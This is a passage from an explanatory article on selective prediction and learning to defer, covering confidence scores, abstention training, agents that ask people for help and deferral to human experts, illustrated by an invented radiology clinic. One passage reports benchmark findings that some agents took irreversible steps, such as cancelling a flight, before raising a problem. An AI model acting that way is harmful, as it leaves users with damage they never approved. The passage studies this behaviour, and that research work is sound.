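Setting a separate guaranteed threshold for each group addresses the problem directly but has a drawback. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They first used a single threshold with a 10% error limit, chosen with the same kind of binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv's. When the mix of question groups shifted moderately, the single threshold broke the limit for a group in up to 47% of trials.

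Their alternative arranges the questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, topics below, and combinations of topic and difficulty at the bottom. Each node gets its own threshold. A question starts at the most specific node it belongs to and moves up to a broader one if that node has no valid threshold or the model's confidence falls below it. For all the guarantees to hold at once, the method divides δ by the number of nodes, which makes it harder for small groups to get a valid threshold. With five nodes, an overall δ of 0.05 and a 10% limit, a node needs at least 44 answered questions without a single error to get a threshold.

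On the ARC Challenge benchmark, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, one of these two models answered nothing and the other still went slightly over the limit. The guarantee is exact only for a version that sets the thresholds at each level of the tree on separate data. The version Salem and colleagues deploy reuses the data to keep coverage up, which loosens the bound on its error. The average loosening is below 1 percentage point, but it can reach 34 points on the small ARC dataset, which leaves almost no guarantee when the limit is 10%. Someone also has to define the groups beforehand, so the clinic could not have given the surgical ward its own threshold if it had never recorded which scans came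 from there.

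## Where the model's confidence comes from

Chow's rule and the guaranteed threshold both use a confidence score, so they work only as well as that score ranks likely errors below likely successes.

### Scores for classifiers

The confidence score that takes the least computation is softmax response, the highest probability in the network's final layer. The network produces one raw number per label, and the softmax function raises e to each of these numbers and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the confidence is 93.6%. Softmax response is the best possible score if these are the exact posterior probabilities. Sarkar and colleagues state that calibrated probabilities are enough, but calibration alone does not make a score useful.

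An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks all give one scan a 70% chance of disease, while for another scan three give 98% and two give 28%. The average is 70% both times. The agreement on the first scan suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, while the disagreement on the second suggests that the training data had few scans like it. Recording the spread as well as the average distinguishes the two cases, but the clinic has to train and run five networks.

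Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network. During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one part. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same scan 30 times, each run uses a slightly different network and the answers vary. This avoids training several networks, but the variants all come from the same training run, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

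A separate error predictor is a second model that estimates whether the first one is right. Engineers run the first model on labelled cases it did not see in training, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train the second model on those marks. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, did this for six language models, using each model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer). They scored confidence by the quality of the resulting decisions to trust or withhold an answer, with 1 as a perfect score. On a task where the models had to call software tools, their best predictor reached 0.88, compared with 0.53 for the models' own probabilities and 0.78 for the best simpler correction. On summaries of scientific papers, the predictor reached 0.78 and the simpler corrections 0.77, so training a predictor gained too little there to justify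 the extra work.

### Why unfamiliar cases can get high confidence

Suppose a model predicts a disease from a blood marker, and the patients in its training data had readings between 3 and 5.5. The model learns that the odds of disease are e^(10(x − 4.2)), where x is the reading. It gives a 50% chance of disease at 4.2, 88% at 4.4 and 99.97% at 5. A nurse then leaves out the decimal point and enters 42 instead of 4.2. The formula gives a probability so close to 100% that a computer would normally round it to 100%, though the patient's real chance is 50%.

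The model's confidence grows with a case's distance from the boundary between labels, but doesn't account for its distance from the training data. Many neural networks behave the same way far from their data, because they are built from straight-line pieces and the outermost pieces go on forever. Softmax adds to the problem by dividing 100% among the labels the model has. If a clinic's model receives a picture of a hand instead of a chest, it still splits the full 100% between "disease" and "no disease".

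Ensembles help only if the networks extrapolate differently. Five networks trained on the same blood readings would all have learned that higher means sicker, so all five would be certain about a reading of 42. A more direct safeguard is to check whether the case resembles the training data, as the healthcare system did when it withheld predictions for patients younger than any in its training data. A range check is enough for a single blood reading, but for images somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

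### When the order is enough

Three versions of the invented clinic's model give the same answer on every scan and differ only in the confidence they report.

| Group | Model's accuracy | Reader's accuracy | Calibrated version reports | Overconfident version reports | Underconfident version reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: clear | 98% | 95% | 98% | 99.9% | 70% |
| B: faint | 80% | 90% | 80% | 99% | 65% |
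| C: poor image quality | 60% | 55% | 60% | 95% | 52% |

If the clinic wants the model to answer 70% of scans, all three versions answer group A and get 14 of the 700 wrong. Selective prediction at a chosen coverage uses only the order of the scores, which is the same in each version.

Suppose the clinic knows the reader's accuracy on each group and gives every scan to whichever is more likely to be right, the model or the reader. The calibrated version passes group B to the reader, since its 80% confidence is below the reader's 90% accuracy. The overconfident version reports 99% and keeps group B, which loses 20 correct answers. The underconfident version passes every group to the reader, who gets 26 fewer scans right than the model on groups A and C. Comparing the model with a person therefore requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy, and the estimate of the person's accuracy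 must be accurate too.

Chow's rule with a stated refusal penalty has the same weakness. At c = 0.15, the overconfident version answers all 1,000 scans for a total loss of 94, the underconfident version refuses them all for a loss of 150, and the calibrated version has a loss of 59. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports both failures in language models that either carry out their own decision or pass it to a person, with separate costs for errors and labour. Overconfident models carried out decisions they should have passed on, and underconfident ones passed on decisions they could have handled.

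With enough labelled cases, the clinic can repair either faulty version. It counts how often the model is right when it reports 99%, finds 80%, and uses 80% from then on. A poor ranking of cases by confidence is harder to fix. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. Its scores are miscalibrated by 25 points, but any threshold between them separates right from wrong perfectly. A system that required 90% confidence would trust none of the answers until somebody corrected the scores.

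The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of how well confidence scores are ordered. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect order gets 1. The clinic's model gets about 0.83 in all three versions.

*System Switch* (2026) measured how much it helps to choose by confidence when a fast model passes some of its decisions to a slower reasoning model. For a fast model whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, passing on the least confident 30% gave an accuracy 15 percentage points higher than passing on a random 30%. For two models with AUROCs of about 0.6, choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random. A high AUROC did not guarantee a gain. One fast model with an AUROC of 0.86 was already right 86% of the time, but passing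 half its decisions to a slower model that was right 69% of the time lowered the combined accuracy to 83%.

### Scores for language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, their product is 36%. Longer answers get lower products, so some systems use the geometric mean instead, which is 71% here. Both numbers measure how likely the wording is, so "Paris" and "the French capital" can be equally correct answers to a question and still have very different probabilities.

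Semantic entropy measures confidence by how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The system generates several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, eight with one meaning and two with another give 0.5, and ten different meanings give 2.3. A low value counts as high confidence. The method requires ten extra answers per question, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

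Self-verification asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small models with multiple-choice questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were these:

| Confidence score | AUROC, ARC-Challenge | Error at 50% coverage, ARC-Challenge | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Error at 50% coverage, TruthfulQA |
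| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token probability | 0.56 | 36% | 0.59 | 39% |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.75 | 15% | 0.74 | 26% |
| Self-verification | 0.89 | 12% | 0.67 | 35% |

ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, while TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its own reasoning is weak but not when it is fluently stating something false, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The product score is also used to select the answers, so some of its lower error may come from better answers instead of better ranking by confidence.

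Self-verification did worse with some other models. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model, TinyLlama, had an AUROC of 0.36, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewording the verification question changed the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.55. In some tests self-verification ranked answers better but made calibration worse. An organisation would have to test it on its own questions before relying on it.

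Captions need another kind of score, because there are too many possible captions to give each one a probability. Sarkar and colleagues use a separate model that measures how well a caption matches an image. Its similarity scores can show which of two captions fits an image better, but a single threshold works poorly because typical scores vary by subject. The researchers therefore compare the caption's score with those of similar but wrong captions.

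### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a language model to abstain by itself instead of applying a threshold to a score. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to end each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether it got that question right before fine-tuning. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an amount in between, usually 0, for "I don't know".

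A model trained this way answers a fixed share of questions, which makes it hard to compare with a threshold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared error rates when both methods answered the same share of questions. If a trained model answered 73%, they set a threshold on the model it was trained from so that this model also answered 73%. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, three sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

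At a fixed coverage, training can reduce errors by improving either the choice of which questions to abstain on or the answers themselves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to abstain on 30. If 24 of those 30 answers would have been wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects four more answers than it spoils, 12 errors remain and the risk is 17%. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects exactly. With TruthRL, 84.3% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on the mean token probability, 74.8% for self-verification and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy therefore came from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain.

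This suggests training the model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a threshold. The researchers did this, and their confidence score came from a simple error predictor that takes the model's activations as input. They fitted the predictor after the training, which had often weakened the model's own confidence signals. The table gives the error rate among answered questions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

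| Abstention method | Error rate of the trained model | Threshold on the starting model (semantic entropy) | Accuracy training, then a threshold (error predictor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Each row has its own coverage, so the rows can't be compared with one another. Even a threshold on the starting model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. The result against TruthRL was closer. Accuracy training followed by a threshold had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average, across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. All of that average gain came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, while TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models. The tests covered only small models and short factual questions.

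The threshold's clearer advantage is that it gives more control over coverage. If a model is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering under TruthRL is 2p − 1. If abstaining earns a reward of a, the model should answer when p is above (1 + a)/2, which is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of (1 − a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore require 25%, 50% and 75% confidence, and coverage should fall a lot from one to the next. In eight of the nine settings, it varied by less than five points. Applying a threshold after training can only lower coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it already abstains on.

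A model can also decide before it writes an answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after reinforcement learning, where 1 means it always chose correctly. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 without any training, but the model had to write all five answers first. When trained only on the labels "solve" and "delegate", the six models tested kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it.

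### Agents that can ask a person

An AI agent carrying out a task over many steps, such as changing a program or booking a trip, can stop to ask a person a question. This differs from deferring because the person supplies information and the agent then finishes the task.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent can ask for them through a tool that simulates a person, which gives the missing fact if the question is about it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts at the start, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. It obtained 61% of the missing facts, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex obtained 14% of the facts and solved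 5% of the tasks. On the programming tasks, no model that had to ask solved more than 10%.

Some of this drop is built into the benchmark, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and one missing fact is enough to fail. Even so, the agents often guessed when they could have asked. The need for help may also appear only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained only 11% of the missing facts when it had the description of a database task but no access to the database. A rejector that sorted these tasks in advance would have the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-aimed questions led a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions and solve more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and databases.

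Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested agents for both too much caution and too little. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in a single detail. The agent should act in one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for example because a file's date contradicts the official register. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents raised the problem only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before finding that no replacement was available. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at holding back. The tested models were available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

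Models can also ask for help too often, as *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports. We can therefore learn little from how often a model involves a person unless we also know when the person could help.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a maze in which a model and a person each had a piece and only one of them could move per turn, and controlled how far each piece was from the exit. When the person's piece was two steps closer, GPT 5.6 Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games. When it was no closer, the model always moved its own piece. Two other models that could solve the maze alone behaved similarly. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person in 42.5% of games when the person was closer and in 55% when the two were equally close.

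The maze was an easy test of this judgement because the models could see both positions and work out whose route was shorter, whereas the agents in HiL-Bench had to notice that a fact was missing. The maze study also had only four human players, all among its authors.

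## The best rule when the expert can be wrong

When the clinic passes a scan to its radiologist, her mistakes affect the patient just as the model's would, so a rule for deferring has to account for both.

### The system loss

The system loss is the share of all cases that end with a wrong answer, whoever gave it:

L = P(f(x) is wrong and r(x) = 0) + P(h(x, z) is wrong and r(x) = 1).

The first term covers the model's errors on the cases it keeps. The second covers the expert's errors on the cases the model passes on, and it replaces Chow's fixed penalty per refusal. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) start from a version in which errors can have different penalties, then focus on this one, where every error has a penalty of 1.

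For a single case, write m(x) for the highest posterior probability of any label, as in Chow's rule. Write q(x) for the probability that the expert gets the case right, given what the model can see of it. If the model keeps the case, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 − m(x). If it defers, the chance is 1 − q(x). As with Chow's rule, taking the smaller number on each case gives the lowest total:

defer if q(x) ≥ m(x), and otherwise answer with the most probable label.

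If the model and the expert are equally likely to be right, either can decide the case. Mozannar and Sontag prove that no other classifier and rejector using only x has a lower system loss. When there are several experts, the rule compares the model with the expert most likely to be right on that case, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

The rejector doesn't have the expert's side information, so q(x) is an average over whatever she might know. Suppose the radiologist has older scans of the same patient for 150 of the 200 faint scans in group B. She reads 96% of those correctly but only 72% of the other 50, for an average of 90%. The model is right 80% of the time on both kinds, and its input doesn't distinguish them, so the best rule is to defer all 200. If the input recorded which patients had older scans, the rejector could leave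 the other 50 to the model, and the clinic would get four more answers right.

### Chow's rule as a special case

If the expert is wrong with the same probability α on every case, deferring always has an expected loss of α. The model should then defer when its own probability of error, 1 − m(x), is at least α, which is Chow's rule with c = α. If each deferral also carries a fixed penalty γ for the expert's time, then c = α + γ. Suppose a radiologist misreads 10% of every kind of scan, and the time she spends on each reading counts as 0.05 errors. Deferring to her is then equivalent to refusing to predict with a penalty of 0.15.

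The clinic's radiologist misreads 5% of group A, 10% of group B and 45% of group C, so each group has a different price. With a fee, the general rule is to defer when

q(x) − m(x) ≥ γ.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the fee. If a wrong diagnosis costs $2,000, the reader's advantage of 10 percentage points on group B is worth $200 per scan. The clinic should therefore defer the group if a reading costs $150, but let the model answer everything if it costs $300, even though the reader is better at faint scans. The fee may also change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, where the cost of deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting.

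The clinic can also pay to make the expert more accurate. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) derives the best rule for a system that can buy extra information for the expert before she decides. On the poor-quality scans of group C, the reader is right 55% of the time and the model 60%, so deferring them lowers accuracy. If a repeat scan raised the reader's accuracy to 85%, it would be worth paying up to $500 per patient for the scan and the reading together. The system has to make this choice before the result of the repeat scan is available.

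### The thousand scans

These are the eight ways to divide the clinic's three groups between the model and the reader:

| Groups deferred | Readings | Coverage | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100% | 906 |
| C | 100 | 90% | 901 |
| B | 200 | 80% | 926 |
| B and C | 300 | 70% | 921 |
| A | 700 | 30% | 885 |
| A and C | 800 | 20% | 880 |
| A and B | 900 | 10% | 905 |
| A, B and C | 1,000 | 0% | 900 |

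The best division defers only group B, where the reader is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. It gets 20 more scans right than the model alone and 26 more than the reader alone. The reader is slightly less accurate than the model overall, but she is still worth consulting because she is more accurate on a group that the rejector can recognise.

A confidence-only rule can't produce this division. The model's confidence is lower on group C than on group B, so any threshold that defers B also defers C. The best threshold gets 921 right answers, five fewer than the expert-aware rule, and uses 100 more readings. If the reader were right on at least 60% of group C, deferring both groups would be at least as good as deferring B alone. Confidence-only rules go wrong when the expert's accuracy falls faster than the model's on cases where the model has low confidence.

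The clinic might consider a model error worse than a reader error. If a model error counts λ times as much, the model should defer when 1 − q(x) is at most λ(1 − m(x)). At λ = 2, group C also goes to the reader, because the model's 40% error rate counts as 80%, which is higher than the reader's 45%. Group A stays with the model until λ reaches 2.5.

### Deferring to simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues tested whether a model could learn where a decision-maker is weak. They trained models with two objectives. Learning to reject uses a fixed penalty for each case the model passes to the decision-maker, while learning to defer uses the decision-maker's actual loss on that case. Both objectives could also include a penalty for unfairness, measured as the gaps between two groups in false positive and false negative rates.

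One dataset, COMPAS, has records of about 11,000 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend, without treating black and non-black defendants differently. The other has records of about 67,000 patients, grouped by whether they were over or under 70. The task was to predict whether each had any of the illnesses counted by the Charlson Index, which is related to the risk of dying in the next several years.

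Real decisions by judges and doctors were hard to obtain, so the researchers trained other neural networks to stand in for them and gave these networks information that the model lacked. For the patients, this was their main medical condition. For the defendants, it was whether they had gone on to commit a violent crime, which reveals the right answer for those who had. The simulated decision-makers had error rates of 24% on COMPAS and 16% on the patients, compared with 29% and 21% for a model that answered every case.

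The simpler of their two main deferring models takes a trained classifier and defers when its score falls between two thresholds, much as Chow's rule does for a yes/no question. The thresholds can differ between the two groups. The other is a network that also estimates, from the case itself, the probability that it should defer. The network is useful when the decision-maker's accuracy varies between types of case, because thresholds on the score alone can't account for that variation.

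Madras and colleagues simulated three kinds of decision-maker:

- The first was accurate but had no training to be fair. Learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than learning to reject. Most of the improvement was in fairness, since the decision-maker was already accurate.
- The second was highly biased, because its training rewarded unfairness. The deferring model passed on fewer cases overall and deferred at different rates for the two groups, which partly offset the bias. The rejecting model treated this decision-maker no differently from the first.
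- The third was inconsistent. The researchers flipped 30% of its answers about defendants of below-average age, or about male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model. At every deferral rate, the deferring model made the system more accurate than the rejecting model did. The best deferring models also beat both the decision-maker alone and the model that answered everything.

With the inconsistent decision-maker, the deferring model handed over more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged reliably and fewer from the other. On COMPAS, roughly the first 40% of deferred cases improved the system's accuracy, while the first 10% of cases the rejecting model passed were hardly more useful than the last 10%. When Madras and colleagues split the cases into four subgroups, the most accurate deferring models also had the highest accuracy on their weakest subgroup.

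These tests made it fairly easy to learn where the decision-maker was weak, because the random errors depended on age or sex and the model had both as inputs. A real radiologist's weaknesses may not depend on anything in the record. The results show that a model can adapt to a decision-maker with systematic faults, but they give little evidence of how often real experts have such faults.

### When the expert has time for only some cases

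Deferring all of group B takes 200 readings. If the radiologist can do only 100, the confidence-only rule defers group C and the clinic gets 901 scans right, five fewer than if the model had answered everything. The expert-aware rule defers half of group B and the clinic gets 916 right, ten more than with the model alone.

Deferring based on confidence alone can also lower accuracy in practice. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small language model that passed its least confident answers to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B-it. For one version of the small model, passing on 10% of answers lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. For another, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.4%, but the paper doesn't claim a difference because it reports no margin of error for the gap. On the second version's test, Gemma alone was right 87.5% of the time and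 corrected the small model on only 37 of 1,218 questions. Even a perfect rule, deferring exactly those 37, would have reached only 95.7%.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove the best rule for a fixed model when people can take only a limited share of cases. Passing a case to a person lowers the expected system loss by the model's expected loss on that case minus the person's. The best rule therefore ranks cases by this gap and passes on those with the largest gaps, stopping at the cap or when the gap reaches zero. The cap has the same effect as a fixed penalty on each deferred case, just large enough to keep the number of deferrals within the limit. In the clinic, raising the cap by one reading prevents 0.1 errors on average until it reaches 200 readings, when there are no faint scans left to defer. Raising it further prevents no more errors.

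The person's expected loss has to account for disagreement between experts. Suppose a patient's true blood pressure is 120, and half the nurses read 110 and half read 130. Their average reading is right, but whichever nurse takes the measurement will be off by 10. Okati and colleagues prove that, with squared error as the loss, replacing experts with their average prediction underestimates their expected loss.

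A clinic may have other limits besides the number of readings. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the best rule under several limits at once, such as a cap on the expert's workload and a limit on how unequally the system treats different groups. It extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about catching as many true cases as possible for a given rate of false alarms.

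### Eye scans and spare readings

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied this kind of ranking to diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina and can cause blindness. Their algorithm uses a photograph of the back of the eye to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. For the test photographs, they had independent grades from many doctors, as well as a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which they treated as the truth.

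The algorithm was wrong about 4% of the time and the doctors about 5.5%, but the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm on about 5% of the photographs. Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those where its predicted advantage was largest. The doctors graded the rest, and the overall error rate fell to about 3.5%.

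Part of the gain came from collecting more grades for each remaining photograph. The total number of doctors' grades stayed the same, so if the algorithm took half the photographs, each of the others could get two grades instead of one. In the clinic, three readers with independent errors, each right 90% of the time on group B, would give a correct majority on about 97% of those scans. On group C, where each is right 55% of the time, the majority would be right only about 57% of the time, still below the model's 60%. Real doctors often struggle with the same blurred image, so extra readings probably help less than in this calculation.

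Raghu and colleagues also tried ranking the photographs only by how unsure the algorithm was, which requires no data on doctors. This beat both full automation and the doctors alone, but it gained less than ranking by the predicted difference between the algorithm's errors and the doctors'. Ranking by the true difference did much better than ranking by the predicted difference, so a better prediction of who will be wrong could have improved the system further. The network for doctors' errors learned from disagreement among doctors, so doctors who all made the same mistake on a photograph would look reliable.

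Raghu and colleagues also used the ranking to find a set of photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. This set contained 35% of the photographs when they used the algorithm's uncertainty alone, and 44% when they used both predictions. An organisation that considers machine errors many times worse than human ones could still automate a set like this. On a second dataset with noisier labels, the error-free share was smaller, and uncertainty alone did better than the two predictions. The researchers attribute this to two early mistakes in one of three training runs. A claim of zero errors can therefore depend on very few photographs.

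### The rule depends on the model

Okati and colleagues compared their method with confidence-only triage on real human judgements. One dataset had 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five people as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other had 10,000 images of galaxies, each labelled by at least 30 people. On both datasets, their method reached the lowest error of any method they tried, with the share of cases going to people capped at 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. The researchers took the most common human label as the truth, which favours the humans, and for the tweets the best policy was to give people almost as many cases as the cap allowed.

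The method also changes the model. Given a cap, it finds the training cases the model should keep under the current ranking, trains the model on them, ranks the cases again and repeats. Neither the true label nor the person's answer is known in advance for a new case, so a second network predicts who should decide.

An artificial example with 72 data points shows why the model should change too. The task was to predict a number from x. The true curve was steep in some regions and shallow in others, but the model could only fit a single smooth S-shaped curve. The simulated expert gave the true value plus random noise, which was larger in some regions than in others.

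| Model | Who decides | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all cases | Model alone | 0.0053 |
| Trained on all cases | Best division for this model | 0.0020 |
| Retrained for the cases it keeps | Best division for the first model | 0.0031 |
| Retrained for the cases it keeps | Best division for this model | 0.0009 |

The best division cut the first model's error by more than half. Retraining the model cut the remaining error by more than half, because the model could fit some regions closely and leave the others to the expert. But with the old division, the retrained model did worse than the original because it had to answer cases it was no longer trained to handle.

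## Training the classifier and the rejector

The best deferral rule compares the model's chance of being right on a case with the expert's. The clinic doesn't know either chance, so it has to learn the rule from past scans. For each scan, it needs the image, the true diagnosis and the radiologist's answer. Ideally, it would then adjust the classifier and the rejector to minimize the system loss on those scans.

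Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss almost never shows which direction that is, because it only counts errors. Suppose a scan shows no disease, and the network scores it 2.1 for "disease" and 1.7 for "no disease". Moving the scores to 2.0 and 1.8 would be progress, but the answer would still be "disease" and the error count would stay the same. The count changes only when the two scores cross, and then by a whole error. Deferral makes this harder, because a classifier's error counts only if the rejector doesn't send the case to a person, so improving the classifier may not lower the loss until the rejector changes too.

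Researchers instead train with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls gradually as the scores improve. Such a loss is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model produces the best possible rule.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate loss for deferral with any number of labels. They treat "defer" as one more label. A network for K labels gets K + 1 outputs, which softmax turns into probabilities. Write p(y) for the output on the true label and p(defer) for the output on deferral. The loss on one training case is

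−log p(y) − [expert right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert answered this case correctly and 0 if not. After training, the system defers when p(defer) is at least as high as every label's output. Otherwise it answers with the label that has the highest output.

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. If the expert got the case wrong, it is the only term, and the network learns to predict the label. If the expert got the case right, the loss rewards raising the probabilities of both the correct label and deferral, but together they cannot exceed 100%. The loss depends only on whether the expert was right, not on which wrong answer they gave.

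To see why minimising this loss gives the best rule, take many cases that look identical to the model. Let η(i) be the posterior probability of label i, and q the expert's chance of being right. The average loss on these cases is

−Σ η(i) log p(i) − q log p(defer).

The weights η(i) add up to 1, so with q the total is 1 + q. A sum like this is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight, which gives

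p(i) = η(i) / (1 + q) and p(defer) = q / (1 + q).

Every output has the same denominator, so the highest output corresponds to the larger of two quantities, the posterior probability of the most likely label and the expert's accuracy. The optimal rule compares the same two quantities.

For a faint scan in the invented clinic's group B, the likelier label has a posterior of 0.8 and the reader is right 90% of the time. The outputs are 0.8/1.9, or about 0.42, for the likelier label, 0.11 for the other label and 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, for deferral. Deferral has the highest output, so the scan goes to the reader. For a clear scan in group A, the label's output is 0.503 and the deferral output is 0.487, so the model classifies the scan itself.

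*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves that any consistent loss for ordinary classification, not only the logarithmic one, can be turned into a consistent loss for deferral. It also bounds the excess system loss when training stops short of the exact minimum, as it always does. For two labels and costs of at most 1, the bound guarantees a system loss within one percentage point of the best only if the surrogate loss is within about 0.000003 of its minimum. Training can do much better than this worst-case bound, but consistency alone gives little information about how good a real system will be.

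### A classifier trained without the expert

A simpler approach is staged training. Engineers train the classifier on the labels alone, then train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers when the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. Raghu and colleagues used a similar method on their eye scans. With unlimited data and flexible models, staged training also produces the best rule. It can do worse when the classifier is too simple to handle every case, because the classifier uses its limited capacity on cases that the expert would have handled anyway.

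Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two labels. The expert labels every case in the larger group correctly. Part of that group has a complicated curved boundary, and the labels in the rest depend on side information that the classifier isn't given. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels well. A classifier trained on all the cases to make the fewest errors overall probably ends up with a line that fits neither group. It is better for the classifier to learn the smaller group's line and ignore the larger group, while the rejector learns to tell the groups apart. The retrained model in the artificial example by Okati and colleagues works the same way.

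Charusaie and colleagues bound how much worse staged training can be than joint training on yes/no questions. They measure a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. If the classifier's VC dimension is d, then for some mix of cases and some expert, staged training has a system loss at least 1/(d + 1) higher than joint training. This guaranteed worst-case gap is 25 percentage points for straight lines in a plane, but only 0.1 points for a class with a VC dimension of 999. They prove that, for suitably chosen classes, the gap is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. Joint training therefore matters most for small classifiers. A large classifier can usually learn its task without knowing who the expert is, though it may still need to defer.

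Staged training can use more of the data when the expert has answered only some of the training cases. A hospital may have 100,000 scans with a confirmed diagnosis and one radiologist's answers on 2,000 of them. Staged training can use all 100,000 for the classifier and the 2,000 for the rejector, while the basic form of joint training can use only the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues prove a better error bound for staged training in this situation, as long as the class of classifiers contains the best one.

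An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared joint and staged training, using a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the others. Joint training did better with small networks, but its advantage shrank as the classifier grew. Staged training did better when the expert had labelled only a small share of the photographs. Joint training improved when the network learned from all the photographs before learning to defer, but it still did worse than staged training when there were few expert labels.

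### The weight α

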